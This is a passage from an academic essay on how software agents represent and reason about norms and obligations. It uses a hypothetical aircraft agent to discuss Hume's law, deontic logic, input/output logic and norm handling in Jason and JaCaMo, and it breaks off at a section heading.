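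Designers put constitutive norms in different places. The agents of Criado and colleagues hold institutional facts as beliefs, each with a degree of certainty between 0 and 1, and keep norms in a separate set. Boella and colleagues, whose model they discuss, describe a whole normative system as if it were an agent, with constitutive norms as its beliefs and regulative norms as its goals. The models serve different purposes, since the first describes a member of an institution and the second describes the institution itself. Still, the rule that makes speeding an offence is outside the beliefs in the first model and among them in the second, and neither placement seems to cause problems.

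The speed limit is harder to place because the phrase has two meanings. It can mean the number that the authority has set, or it can mean that driving faster is forbidden. *Mind the Is-Ought Gap* (Singer, 2015) discusses an invented word whose meaning includes a prohibition. "To flurg" means to do something that one ought not to do in front of children, so "Lauren is in front of children" implies that Lauren ought not to flurg. If "speed limit" has its second meaning, "the speed limit is 50" likewise implies "U ought not to go faster" without a further premise. A program that stores `limit(50)` has only a number, so the prohibition has to come from a separate rule or goal, as it does in Rakow's missions.

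### Prior's dilemma

If facts and norms were completely separate, one part of U's program could maintain the facts without ever touching the norms. This would require that facts alone never entail a duty. Philosophers call that thesis Hume's law, after David Hume, who complained that moral writers move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. Arthur Prior accepted the law as a young man, as Charles Pigden recounts in *Logic and the autonomy of ethics* (1989), but later found an argument against it. *A neglected reply to Prior's dilemma* (Beall, 2011) gives a compact version of the argument that fits U well.

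Let *p* be "ALPHA is closed" and let O*q* be "U must report ALPHA". The mixed sentence is *p* ∨ O*q*, "ALPHA is closed or U must report it". Assume that every sentence is either factual or normative, but not both, and that the negation of a factual sentence is factual.

1. Suppose the mixed sentence is normative. It follows from *p*, because a disjunction is true whenever one of its parts is. So a fact alone entails a normative sentence.
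2. Suppose the mixed sentence is factual. Then ¬*p*, "ALPHA is not closed", is factual too, and together they entail O*q*. So two facts entail a duty.

Hume's law fails whether the mixed sentence "ALPHA is closed or U must report it" counts as a fact or a norm. In classical logic, the sentence is equivalent to "if ALPHA is not closed, U must report it", an ordinary conditional norm, so it is not just a logician's trick. General rules have the same structure. Vranas (2010), in comments on a paper by Greg Restall and Gillian Russell, showed that "Every citizen ought to vote" does not count as normative on their definition. The rule means that each person either is not a citizen or ought to vote, so it has a factual part.

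Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, later gave a definition that avoids this problem. A sentence is normative if changing only the norms, with every fact held fixed, can turn it from true to false, and otherwise it is not. The mixed sentence is normative, because its truth depends on the norms whenever ALPHA is open, so step 2 no longer starts from facts alone. Step 1 remains, and Russell allows it by weakening the law to say that facts never entail a normative sentence unless they guarantee that no change in the norms could make it false. If ALPHA is closed, the mixed sentence is true under any norms, so *p* may entail it.

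The exception also covers a 1964 argument by George Mavrodes. If "ought" implies "can", then "U cannot fly at 30,000 feet" entails "U has no duty to fly at 30,000 feet". Von Wright takes this view of commands that nobody could obey. On this view, a fact about U's engines can determine whether U has a duty.

Russell's classes do not help much with a belief set, which contains everything that follows from what U has stored. If U believes that ALPHA is closed, its belief set also contains "ALPHA is closed or U must report it", "ALPHA is closed or U must land in Oslo", and so on for every duty that anyone could formulate. Russell's definition classes all of these sentences as norms, although none of them gives U anything to do. When ALPHA reopens and U gives up the belief that it is closed, U must also give up every such sentence that rested only on that belief. So U cannot update the factual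 half of its belief set without changing the normative half. Classing these sentences as facts does not help, because U might hear one of them from a reliable source, learn that ALPHA is open, and derive a duty from "facts" alone.

Maitzen reports a solution from the philosopher Karmo, who suggested that the same sentence may be ethical in one situation and not in another. The mixed sentence could then be factual while ALPHA is closed and normative while it is open. A program that used this approach would have to sort its beliefs again every time a fact changed.

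None of this prevents a designer from dividing a belief base. The base is finite, the idle sentences are not in it, and the programmer chooses the form of each entry. Jason's rules have a single statement as their head, so the programmer cannot store the mixed sentence as a disjunction and has to pick one of these:

```
obliged(u, achieve, reported(alpha), 360) :- ~closed(alpha).
closed(alpha) :- ~obliged(u, achieve, reported(alpha), 360).
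```

The two lines would be equivalent if `~` were classical negation, but in the program they support different conclusions. The first gives U a duty when it believes that ALPHA is open. The second lets U conclude that ALPHA is closed when it believes it has no duty to report ALPHA. A designer can therefore sort entries by their heads and put those headed `obliged` with the norms.

Gerhard Schurz, another defender of Hume's law, also sorts sentences by their wording, into descriptive, normative and mixed. Russell objects that this requires a list of normative words in advance, when the dispute is often about which words belong on the list. That dispute doesn't arise for `obliged`, because a programmer invented the word.

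Facts and norms are not fully separate in the base, since the rules headed `obliged` have facts in their bodies. The division also depends on how the programmer wrote the entries. In a richer language, one entry could read "ALPHA is open and U must report it", which would belong in neither file until someone split it in two. Prior's argument thus rules out dividing everything U believes into two self-contained halves, but it does not rule out dividing what U has stored into two files.

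### Pairs of worlds and norms

The philosopher Allan Gibbard represents the contents of beliefs in a way that makes it unnecessary to sort sentences into factual and normative ones. He holds that normative assertions express a state of mind. He recalls in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (Gibbard, 2009) that he called this state "accepting a system of norms" in his 1990 book. To show how such states combine with ordinary beliefs, he pairs each possible world with each system of norms. A judgement then rules out some of the pairs. His later version replaces the systems of norms with plans for what to do in every conceivable situation.

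Two worlds and two systems of norms are enough to see how this works.

| | N1: report after passing ALPHA | N2: no reports required |
|---|---|---|
| W1: U has passed ALPHA | U must report | No duty |
| W2: U has not passed ALPHA | No duty | No duty |

At first U knows nothing, so all four pairs are open. It rules out the bottom row when it learns that it has passed ALPHA, and the right-hand column when it learns that N1 applies. In the one pair left, U must report, so U has again reached the obligation by detachment.

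Singer defines a factual sentence as one that, if true in a world under one system of norms, is true in that world under all of them. Such a sentence covers whole rows, as "U has passed ALPHA" covers the top row. A purely normative sentence, such as "N1 applies", would cover whole columns. "U must report" covers a single cell, so it is neither, and a designer who wants to know whether U has this duty has to check both the world and the system of norms.

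Such mixed sentences are the normal case. Four cells can form 16 different sets, and each set is a possible content of belief. Four of the sets consist of whole rows and four of whole columns, counting the empty set and the full table in both groups. That makes six pure contents and ten mixed ones. With *m* worlds and *n* systems of norms there are 2<sup>*mn*</sup> contents, of which 2<sup>*m*</sup> + 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 2 are pure. For ten worlds and ten systems, that is 2,046 out of about 10<sup>30</sup>. Although the table keeps the two dimensions separate, almost every possible content of belief involves both.

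The table also explains Prior's dilemma. The mixed sentence "U has not passed ALPHA or U must report it" is true in every cell except the top right. Someone who believes that U has not passed ALPHA has already ruled out the top row, so the sentence follows from that belief and adds no information about norms. For someone who believes that U has passed ALPHA, only the top row remains, and the sentence rules out N2.

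Singer turns this into a proof. The factual premises of a valid argument cover whole rows. Because the argument is valid, its conclusion covers at least the same cells. Adding the conclusion to the premises therefore removes no cells, and every system of norms stays open to the person in every world the premises allow. Singer's version of Hume's law is that facts never entail anything normative about the situations in which those facts hold.

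One can use the table without accepting Gibbard's view of what norms are. Sinnott-Armstrong objects to Gibbard that one could analyse beliefs about causes in the same way, by pairing causal laws with the other facts, and nobody would conclude that causes are not real. Gibbard's device therefore suits people who believe in objective norms just as well, which is an advantage for a designer.

### Is the split only practical?

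A sceptic can argue that U's designer has no better reason to separate norms from facts than to separate weather from traffic. U's normative beliefs are beliefs that certain norms are in force, and whether a norm is in force depends on what controllers and regulators have done. A full description of the world would include their acts, so it would settle which column of the table applies, and the second dimension would become part of the first.

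The vocabulary gives another reason to doubt that the division is principled. Railton (1992), in *Nonfactualism about normative discourse*, observes that many concepts, including "reason for action" and "good", have both explanatory and normative uses, and doubts that Gibbard can sort facts from values term by term. "Clearance" and "controlled airspace" seem to have both uses too. Even plain classifications may not be purely factual. Landrum, in *Non-Epistemic Disagreements*, applies Gibbard's pairs to the belief that Secretariat, a racehorse, is an athlete, and treats it as a kind of conditional commitment. If deciding what to call an athlete already involves a plan, there may be few purely factual entries left. Sinnott-Armstrong's comparison with causes suggests that a second dimension is easy to introduce, because one could be drawn for causal laws as well.

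Much of this is correct, but U could still go wrong if it treated the two kinds alike. The designer can put weather and traffic in one file and handle them by the same rules without changing how U flies. However, if the designer replaces `obliged(u, maintain, altitude(5000), new_clearance)` with `altitude(5000)`, U loses its record of the duty, as it did when Jørgensen's simpler pairing kept only the content of a command. Any arrangement of files needs some mark to separate what is the case from what has to be the case. Within a single file, the word `obliged` does this.

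Causal laws fail the same check. If U believes that full throttle makes it climb, but it applies full throttle and sinks, it should doubt the law, its sensors or its engine. It would be absurd for U to keep the law unchanged and record a violation by the aircraft. Causal laws can be listed separately in a table, but a mismatch with one calls for the same treatment as a mismatch with any other factual belief.

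The argument about regulators' acts is harder to answer. The sceptic is right about an agent that only has to know which norms are in force. A historian's database of old air regulations, for example, needs only facts. But U also has to decide whether to act on its norms. A full description of what the controller has said, and of its effect under the regulations, does not determine whether U will treat the instruction as settling its altitude. If the columns stand for the norms that U might act on, rather than the norms in force, they cannot be reduced to the rows. The second dimension then concerns adoption, however, and one could say that the division is now between beliefs and goals rather than facts and norms.

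Duties do not quite fit on either side of that line. A goal is gone once U drops it, but refusing a duty does not cancel it, as Castelfranchi noted. When the world does not match a goal, U can act or change the goal, but it has no authority to change an inconvenient duty. U therefore needs to treat an entry about a duty as a fact when checking whether the entry is true, and as a standard when checking whether it has fulfilled the duty.

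This makes the distinction principled, but it separates two ways of checking, and one entry may need both. Logic alone may not establish more than that. In *What kind of is-ought gap*, Magnus and Mandle reject the assumption behind most of the debate, that logic or semantics must make the gap between "is" and "ought" simply real or simply unreal.

Where the entries live is then a matter of convenience, as is the exact point at which an institutional fact gives way to a duty. For the taxiing speed, U's designer could write

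```
posted_limit(50).
obliged(u, maintain, speed_at_most(L), leave_taxiway) :- posted_limit(L).
```

or could store the duty directly, with the number 50 in it. Both versions give U the same duty today. If the airport changes the limit to 40, the first needs one new number, which a camera could supply, and the second needs someone to notice that a duty has changed.

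## When an obligation can be treated as an ordinary proposition

In Jason, `obliged(u, achieve, reported(alpha), 360)` is an atom like `altitude(5000)`. The interpreter can look it up or derive it from a rule, but has no built-in rules about obligation. U would fly the same way if the programmer had replaced `obliged` everywhere with an arbitrary word such as `purple`. Logicians have usually treated "it is obligatory that" as an operator with its own laws. If those laws are right, Jason does not derive conclusions that follow from U's obligations.

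*Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) presents the standard theory, in which every situation has a set of ideal alternatives and O*p* is true when *p* is true in all of them. So if *p* logically implies *q*, then O*p* implies O*q*, because *q* is true wherever *p* is. This looks useful because it lets U derive a duty to report its altitude from a duty to report its time and altitude.

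The same law produces a puzzle that Alf Ross published in 1944. "You mail the letter" implies "you mail the letter or burn it", so a duty to mail the letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it. *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law. Alf Ross's Insights* gives an equivalent version that sounds worse, "if you don't mail the letter, burn it". Likewise, U's duty to report ALPHA implies a duty to report ALPHA or dump its fuel.

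Pigozzi and van der Torre say that Ross's paradox is usually attributed to the way people use the word "or". The paradox would rarely mislead a person, since burning the letter still violates the original duty, but a program is more vulnerable. If U took derived duties one at a time and looked for the quickest way to fulfil each, it could dump its fuel and count one of them as done.

### Duties with atomic contents

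Engesser and Ciabattoni block the paradox by restricting what can follow O. They start from a weak logic by Brian Chellas, in which each possible world has a list of sets of worlds. O*p* is true at a world if the set of all *p*-worlds is on its list. If a set is on the list, so is every set that includes it, so Ross's inference is still valid at this point. The logic allows conflicting obligations, because the *p*-worlds and the not-*p*-worlds can both be on the list without their overlap being on it.

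They then allow O and F ("it is forbidden that") only in front of an atom or another duty of the same form. O*report*, F*descend* and OF*descend* are well formed, but O(*report* ∧ *climb*) and O(*report* ∨ *dump*) are not. "And", "or" and "not" can still connect whole duties, as in O*report* ∧ ¬F*descend*. Engesser and Ciabattoni took the idea partly from Mīmāṃsā, a Sanskrit philosophical school that understood each command as having a single goal.

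Engesser and Ciabattoni prove in Theorem 4 that a formula of this restricted language has the same truth-value in Chellas's semantics as in classical propositional logic with each duty treated as an atom. Classical logic lets atoms be true or false in any combination, so treating duties as atoms would fail only if the meaning of O excluded some combination. In the full language it does, since O*report* cannot be true while O(*report* ∨ *dump*) is false. They construct a model with one world for every combination of the restricted duties and facts, which shows that none is excluded in the restricted language. In some worlds U reports ALPHA without holding 5,000 feet, so a duty to do one does not imply a duty to do the other. The restricted language also rules out Ross's inference, because it has no formula for the conclusion.

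The theorem depends on Chellas's logic allowing duties to conflict. In standard deontic logic, O*report* and F*report* cannot both be true. A designer who wants to rule out such conflicts can add the clause ¬(O*p* ∧ F*p*) for each atom *p*, and the reasoning remains classical as long as no duty is nested inside another. But then two conflicting instructions would make U's beliefs contradictory.

The restriction makes compound duties harder to express. In Chellas's logic, O(*p* ∧ *q*) implies O*p* ∧ O*q*, but not the other way round, so splitting one duty into two changes its meaning. This matters when acts are required only together. Suppose a controller tells U to turn left and climb, and climbing without turning would take it towards another aircraft. If these were two separate duties, U would fulfil one of them by climbing without turning. The designer can instead introduce a new atom,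 `left_climb`, and state that it is true exactly when U turns left and climbs. The same method works for a duty to land at one of two airports.

This is enough for U to check whether it has fulfilled the duty. It doesn't let U derive a duty to turn left, because classical logic treats an atom as having no internal structure. Even if U knows that `reported(alpha)` and `position_sent(alpha)` are the same act, it cannot infer a duty to do one from a duty to do the other, so the designer has to settle the vocabulary in advance. U's two duties, to report ALPHA and to be at 5,000 feet, already fit the restriction because their contents are atomic.

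### Conditional norms

U's duty to report comes from a conditional norm, "if U has passed ALPHA, it must report it". Writing this norm as *passed* → O*report* lets U detach the duty from the condition by ordinary logic, but it causes two problems. In classical logic, an "if, then" sentence is true whenever its condition is false, so before U reaches ALPHA, "if U has passed ALPHA, it must dump its fuel" is also true, as is every other norm with this condition. U also could not reject the fuel-dumping norm without believing that it has passed ALPHA, because the negation of that norm is "U has passed ALPHA and has no duty to dump its fuel".

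Engesser and Ciabattoni instead make the conditional norm an atom of its own, which they write with a bold letter: **O**(*report* | *passed*). The system's designer specifies which of these norms exist. An axiom connects them with duties:

**O**(*ω* | *φ*) ∧ *φ* → O*ω*

Here *ω* is a restricted content of the kind described above, and *φ* can be any formula of the language. A matching axiom covers prohibitions. The absurd norm about fuel is now simply false, whether or not U has passed ALPHA. The derivation of U's duty has three steps:

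1. **O**(*report* | *passed*) and *passed* are among U's entries.
2. **O**(*report* | *passed*) ∧ *passed* → O*report* is an instance of the axiom.
3. Therefore O*report*.

A program for propositional logic can do this if it receives the axiom instances for the norms that occur in the problem. Engesser and Ciabattoni use this fact to show that deciding whether a formula of their logic can be true is NP-complete and deciding whether it must be true is co-NP-complete, the same as in propositional logic without norms. A designer can give U's norms to an existing SAT solver, a program that searches for truth values that make a formula true.

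The axiom requires the condition to be true. Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, call this factual detachment and contrast it with deontic detachment, which requires only a duty to bring the condition about. If U's flight plan obliges it to pass ALPHA, then even before takeoff, deontic detachment would give U a duty to report ALPHA. U would still have that duty if it strayed off the route and never got there.

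Parent and van der Torre discuss another case of the same fault, from the philosopher John Broome, in another paper, *"Sing and Dance!" Input/Output Logics without Weakening*. In his example, you ought to exercise hard every day, and if you do, you ought to eat heartily. It doesn't follow that someone who never exercises ought to eat heartily. Parent and van der Torre propose drawing only the joint conclusion, that you ought to exercise and eat heartily. That joint duty would again need its own atom in Engesser and Ciabattoni's language.

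### Adding the agent's beliefs

The formulas so far describe which norms and duties exist, while U's belief base contains what U believes about them. To connect the two, Engesser and Ciabattoni add a belief operator, B. B*φ* is true if *φ* is true in every situation the agent considers possible. B̂*φ* is true if *φ* is true in at least one of those situations, which means the agent cannot rule *φ* out.

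The detachment axiom holds in each of these situations, so if U believes the reporting norm and believes that it has passed ALPHA, it also believes that it must report. If the norm is in force and U has passed ALPHA but has never heard of the norm, U must report but doesn't believe that it must. The same is true if U knows the norm but has lost track of its own position.

The logic assumes that an agent's beliefs are consistent, that it believes everything that follows from them, and that it knows what it does and doesn't believe. Engesser and Ciabattoni defend the last assumption for artificial agents that have full access to a consistent belief base and reason about it perfectly. No running program derives everything that follows from its beliefs, but a program can come close for a short list of norms.

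Conditions can mention beliefs too. Suppose a self-driving car must not move right if there is a cyclist beside it. A designer can write the ban for the case where the car believes there is a cyclist, **F**(*right* | B *cyclist*), or for the case where it cannot rule one out, **F**(*right* | B̂ *cyclist*). If a dirty camera leaves the car unsure, only the second ban applies. Jason has a similar distinction between the contexts `cyclist` and `not ~cyclist`. However, the content of a duty cannot be a belief, so the formal language cannot express a duty to know where the cyclists are.

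### The emergency vehicle and the cyclist

Engesser and Ciabattoni use the example of a car to show how an agent could choose an action when it may have to break a norm. An emergency vehicle is approaching from behind. One norm requires the car to move right when this happens, with a penalty of 1 for breaking it. Another forbids moving right if there is a cyclist on that side, with a penalty of 2. The car knows both norms and knows about the emergency vehicle, but does not know whether there is a cyclist.

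| | No cyclist | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 |
| Don't move right | 1 | 1 |

Based on the facts, the car should move right if there is no cyclist and otherwise stay where it is. But it should stay in both cases based on its beliefs, because Engesser and Ciabattoni have the agent compare the worst outcomes consistent with those beliefs, which are 2 for moving and 1 for staying. If the right lane is in fact empty, the car blocks the emergency vehicle unnecessarily.

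They prefer the worst case to an average because the situations an agent considers possible may not be equally likely. This is a fair point, but the worst case ignores likelihood. If the car could estimate the chance *q* of a cyclist, the average weight of moving right would be 2*q*, and moving right would be better than staying whenever *q* is below one half. A car that compares worst cases stays put even when the chance is one in a million, and since no sensor is perfect, it might never give way. Averages would need better weights than 1 and 2, though, because with those a car that estimated a 40 per cent chance of a cyclist would still move right.

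The two verdicts can differ because the conditions of the norms are facts that the car may not know. Engesser and Ciabattoni therefore rewrite the norms in terms of the car's beliefs, with a weight of 1 each:

- **O**(*right* | B *emergency* ∧ ¬B̂ *cyclist*): move right if you believe an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist.
- **F**(*right* | B̂ *cyclist*): don't move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist.

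Staying now carries no penalty by either standard. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that both standards always give the same verdict if the agent's beliefs are correct, all conditions concern its own beliefs, and it has a definite belief about every norm and every content that it doesn't control. In such cases a MaxSAT solver can find the best decision by treating each norm as a weighted clause and minimizing the total weight of the broken clauses. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented this translation to MaxSAT or tested how it scales.

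This agreement weakens the norms, though. With an empty lane on the right, the emergency vehicle waits as long as before, yet there is no longer a violation. Merrell's climb was unlawful under the actual regulation, as the court read it, but would have been lawful under a rule that told pilots to fly at whatever altitude they believed the controller had assigned. Conditions about beliefs are a sensible way to tell an agent what to do, but a designer who also wants to know whether the agent complied with the law should check its behaviour against the norms as the law states them.

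### Keeping norms outside the facts

Engesser and Ciabattoni put norms, duties and facts into one language. Makinson and van der Torre (2007), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, start from the view that norms are neither true nor false and conclude that they should not be formulas at all. They write a norm as an ordered pair (*a*, *x*), where *a* is the condition and *x* is what the norm requires. The norms form a set *G*, and the facts form a separate set *A*. Their simplest operation works out what *G* requires in three steps:

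1. Add to *A* everything that follows from it in classical logic.
2. Find every pair in *G* whose condition is now among the facts, and collect what these pairs require.
3. Add everything that follows from the collected requirements.

If Cn(*X*) stands for everything that follows from *X*, this is

out₁(*G*, *A*) = Cn(*G*(Cn(*A*)))

With the pair (*passed*, *report*) and the fact *passed*, the output contains *report*. It needs no O in front because everything in the output is a requirement. The fact *passed* is not in the output, so U doesn't conclude that it was obliged to pass ALPHA. *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (2017) presents this as the difference from languages such as logic programming, where the conclusions include the facts. Jason's rules work like logic programming in this respect. All conclusions go into one belief set, and the word `obliged` marks the requirements,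 which Makinson and van der Torre keep in a separate output.

Makinson and van der Torre also define a stronger operation that reasons by cases and reuses its own results as conditions. The separation matters here because the operation reduces to classical logic if it can also copy the facts into the output. The output is then whatever follows from the facts together with a plain "if, then" for each norm. The pair (*passed*, *report*) becomes "if U has passed ALPHA, U reports ALPHA", and U would infer from having passed ALPHA that it is reporting ALPHA.

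Ross's paradox still arises here because step 3 adds *report* ∨ *dump* to the output. All the original operations add weaker formulas in this way. *"Sing and Dance!"* extends earlier work by Audun Stolpe on versions that don't. The simplest of these outputs only formulas equivalent to a combination of what the norms require, so a duty to sing and dance doesn't produce a separate duty to sing. This handles jointly required acts without any new atoms. Sun's *Input/Output STIT Logic for Normative Systems* describes another extension that avoids the paradox.

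Speed doesn't clearly favour using a single language for norms and facts either. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) translates reasoning with pairs into problems for SAT solvers, so a designer who keeps norms separate from facts can use these solvers too.

### Conflicting duties

Suppose that one norm requires U to report ALPHA and another forbids it. In the simplest input/output operation, the output contains both *report* and ¬*report*. Since everything follows from a contradiction, step 3 then adds every formula, including a duty for U to dump its fuel. Logicians call this deontic explosion. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic, O*report* and F*report* are different atoms that can both be true, so no duty to dump fuel follows. U can also consistently believe that it has both duties, even if it has no record of which authority each one comes from.

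Makinson and van der Torre deal with the problem by keeping only the largest subsets of the norms whose output is consistent with the facts. Their example is a cottage that must have neither a fence nor a dog, but if it has a dog, it must have both a fence and a warning sign. Suppose the cottage has a dog. The ban on fences and dogs then requires "no dog", which is inconsistent with the facts. The operation therefore sets the ban aside and requires a fence and a sign, which seems to be the right answer.

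However, the answer depends on the wording of the rules. If the ban consists of two norms, "no fence" and "no dog", then "no fence" is consistent with there being a dog, and there are now two largest subsets, one requiring a fence and a sign and the other forbidding a fence. Makinson and van der Torre ask whether this dependence is "a virtue, or a vice" and leave the question open. For an aircraft it looks more like a vice, because an editor who splits one sentence of the regulations into two does not expect to change anyone's duties.

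In Engesser and Ciabattoni's language, the designer has to split the ban because contents are atomic. With a dog at the cottage, the fence is both forbidden and obligatory. The logic can tolerate any conflict but doesn't resolve this one, so the owner's choice depends on the weights the designer gives the two norms. The designer has to give the duty to have a fence more weight than the ban, because building the fence breaks the ban and not building it breaks the duty.

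### Exceptions

Suppose U's airspace also has a rule that aircraft passing a reporting point under radar control must not report it, to keep the frequency clear. A controller would read this as an exception to the reporting norm, but under Engesser and Ciabattoni's axiom the two rules conflict. U must report because it has passed ALPHA, and must not report because it is under radar control. In their logic, learning more facts never cancels a duty the agent has already derived.

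The designer could write the exception into the norm, as **O**(*report* | *passed* ∧ ¬*radar*). This works well if the designer knows all the exceptions beforehand. Alternatively, the designer could give the radar rule a greater weight, as Engesser and Ciabattoni suggest for specific norms in general. U would then correctly stay silent, but its log would show a violation every time it did so.

Logics that rank situations from better to worse have a stranger problem, which Parent (2026) explains in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* with an example by John Horty. You ought not to eat with your fingers, and you ought to put your napkin on your lap, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to eat it with your fingers. Someone who is served asparagus should ignore the rule about fingers but still follow the one about the napkin.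 In these logics, nobody eats with their fingers in the best situations overall, but everybody does in the best situations with asparagus. So none of the best situations overall includes asparagus, and it follows that you ought not to be served any. By the same reasoning, these logics imply that U ought not to be under radar control.

Parent's solution includes a definition of when a specific obligation overrides a general one. Three conditions have to hold:

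- The two obligations require incompatible things.
- The condition of the specific obligation implies the condition of the general one, but not conversely.
- What the general obligation requires is compatible with the condition of the specific one.

The last condition excludes duties that arise from a violation. "If you kill, kill gently" is more specific than "do not kill", but it doesn't override it, because anyone to whom it applies has already broken the general rule. The radar rule meets all three conditions. Parent then stipulates that an agent does not violate a general obligation if it complies with a specific one that overrides it, so U can stay silent without violating the general obligation. To remove the ban on asparagus, he also ranks situations separately by how normal they are, so that an unusual situation is no longer automatically a bad one.

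*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an institution that monitors agents and settles exceptions before any obligation arises. A function called Detach takes the norms and the circumstances, checks which conditions are met, resolves conflicts between the norms that apply, and then returns the obligations in force. Another function, Breach, compares these obligations with what the agent did. Slavkovik and colleagues hold that a norm's condition can be met without the obligation holding, which contradicts Engesser and Ciabattoni's axiom that a norm and its condition are always enough to produce the obligation. They do not specify how Detach resolves conflicts, so a designer would still need something like Parent's definition to program it.

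They also distinguish norms that do not apply from violations that the institution excuses. In one of their examples, a driverless taxi exceeds the speed limit because its passenger is having a medical emergency. The institution records a breach but accepts the justification and waives the fine, without changing the speed limit. U's silence under radar control would not be a breach, because the norm would not apply. If U left 5,000 feet to avoid a collision, the airspace rules would have to settle whether that was an excused breach or no breach at all, and U's log should be able to record either.

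If exceptions can prevent an obligation from arising, U's entry about its duty is a conclusion from what U knows at the moment, and new information can overturn it. Jason handles this with negation as failure:

```
obliged(u, achieve, reported(P), T+60) :-
    reporting_point(P) & passed(P, T) & not radar_control.
```

When U learns that it is under radar control, it can no longer derive the obligation. The obligation is still an ordinary atom, but the reasoning is no longer classical, because in classical logic a new premise never removes a conclusion. If a plan has already copied the obligation into the belief base, U also needs a plan that deletes the copy when U learns `radar_control`.

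### Norms about norms

Because Engesser and Ciabattoni treat a duty as an atom, they can put one duty inside another. Their example is **O**(F*smoking* | F*drinking*), which requires a ban on smoking wherever drinking is forbidden. If drinking is forbidden, it follows that smoking ought to be forbidden, but not that it is, because whoever should have issued the ban may not have done so. Similarly, a regulation might require controllers to forbid entry into closed airspace. U could infer that there ought to be a ban and still find that no controller has issued one.

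Input/output logic cannot express nested obligations directly, since a norm is a pair of formulas and not itself a formula. Parent's language also excludes them. Makinson and van der Torre suggest a possible substitute for future research, a network in which the output of one set of norms becomes the input of another. The requirements of an aviation authority could then serve as conditions for the norms of a control centre. Engesser and Ciabattoni's notation is more direct, but their O has no place for the agent who has the duty. OF*enter* does not specify whether the controller or somebody else ought to issue the ban, so a designer would have to add the agent's name, as U's `obliged` entries already do.

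## Where implemented agents keep norms and how they act on them

Treating duties as atoms lets U infer what follows from them, but U still needs a mechanism to turn a stored duty into a radio call. Designers have stored norms among an agent's beliefs, in a separate file, in dedicated components, or inside the agent's plans. The choice affects which of U's two duties is easy to express and whether U can refuse one.

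### Obligations that arrive as beliefs

JaCaMo is a platform that combines Jason with tools for programming the environment that agents share and the organisation they belong to. Its organisation tool, MOISE, keeps its records in artifacts, which are software objects that agents can observe. When an obligation becomes active, an agent observing the artifact gets a belief of this form:

```
obligation(agent, norm, goal, deadline)
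```

The belief mirrors a property of the artifact. As long as the artifact shows the obligation, U can keep perceiving it, as it does its altitude, so the update step does not delete the belief. But U cannot keep perceiving words that a controller spoke once over the radio, so someone would first have to build an artifact that stores them.

The documentation of MOISE includes a program in which three agents write a paper together. Bob, the editor, sets up the group and the tasks, and Alice and Carol join as writers. Agents commit to bundles of goals, which MOISE calls missions. Alice commits to `mColaborator`, which covers writing the sections, and to `mBib`, which covers the bibliography. Carol commits only to `mColaborator`. In shortened form, her plans for handling these obligations are:

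```
+obligation(Me, N, committed(Me, mColaborator, S), D) : .my_name(Me)
    <- commitMission(mColaborator).
+obligation(Me, N, committed(Me, M, S), D) : .my_name(Me)
    <- .print("Ignoring ", M).
```

When an obligation to commit to `mColaborator` reaches Carol, Jason tries her plans in order. The first plan names this mission, and the context `.my_name(Me)` confirms that the obligation binds Carol and not Alice, so Carol commits. An obligation to commit to `mBib` does not match the first plan, so the second plan, which matches any mission, runs and only prints a message.

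Carol's file also loads a set of standard plans for obedient agents. Alice has no plans of her own for obligations, so she relies on this set and takes on both missions. Carol's own plans come earlier in her file, so Jason tries them first.

Carol still believes she has the obligation she ignored, because neither plan deletes it. But she hasn't weighed reasons for or against complying, because her programmer decided in advance which mission she would ignore. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues criticise JaCaMo for alerting an agent to a new obligation with an event but giving the agent no mechanism for reasoning about whether to comply.

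U could handle its reporting duty with one plan:

```
+obligation(u, N, reported(P), D) <- !report(P).
```

### Norms in a file beside the beliefs

In JaCaMo, the organisation works out which obligations exist. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) moves this work into the JaCaMo agent by adding an engine for NPL(s), a language for writing norms and sanctions. The norms stay in a file called the De Jure, outside the belief base. The engine reads this file once and then keeps comparing the norms' conditions with the agent's beliefs. When a condition comes true, the engine adds the obligation to the belief base, where it can trigger a plan. The programmer no longer has to write a plan that copies derived obligations there.

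U's reporting norm could look like this:

```
norm n1: reporting_point(P) & passed(P, T)
    -> obligation(u, true, reported(P), '60 seconds')
       if unfulfilled: late(u).

sanction-rule late(A): not emergency(A) -> sanction(A, explain_delay).
```

The obligation's four places hold the agent, a condition that must stay true for the obligation to remain active, the goal and the deadline. Here the condition is `true`. If U does not report in time, the engine checks the sanction rule and adds `sanction(u, explain_delay)` to the belief base unless U has an emergency. In an emergency, U has still violated its obligation but is not sanctioned, like the speeding taxi with the sick passenger.

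The altitude duty fits this form less well because obligations in NPL(s) are achievement obligations. With the goal `altitude(5000)`, U would fulfil its duty immediately and could then descend without violating anything. The programmer can instead use a prohibition, which the language also supports, to forbid U to leave 5,000 feet.

Another difficulty is that the controller's instruction arrives in flight, but the engine reads the De Jure file only once. The programmer can work around this by writing a general norm about whatever altitude the controller has assigned. Each new instruction is then a fact in the belief base, and the file does not have to change.

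The belief base also holds what Yan and colleagues call the De Facto, a record of past decisions about sanctions, how the agent carried them out and whether they worked. They applied the design to the control system of a laboratory plant that fills yogurt bottles. If a valve's flow estimate is often wrong, the agent in charge of the filling station tells the valve's agent to adjust it. After three violations in a row, the station's agent orders the valve to clean itself. After five, the plant's agent can stop sending orders to that station or call for a human to repair it.

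These sanctions are corrections more than threats, because nothing in the design makes the valve's agent fill bottles more carefully to avoid a cleaning. A sanction is also just another entry, with no effect until something responds to it. The filling station needs a plan that starts with `+sanction(...)`, and U would need one to explain its delay. Yan and colleagues have not yet measured the effect of sanctions in the physical plant.

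### Ranking obligations against desires

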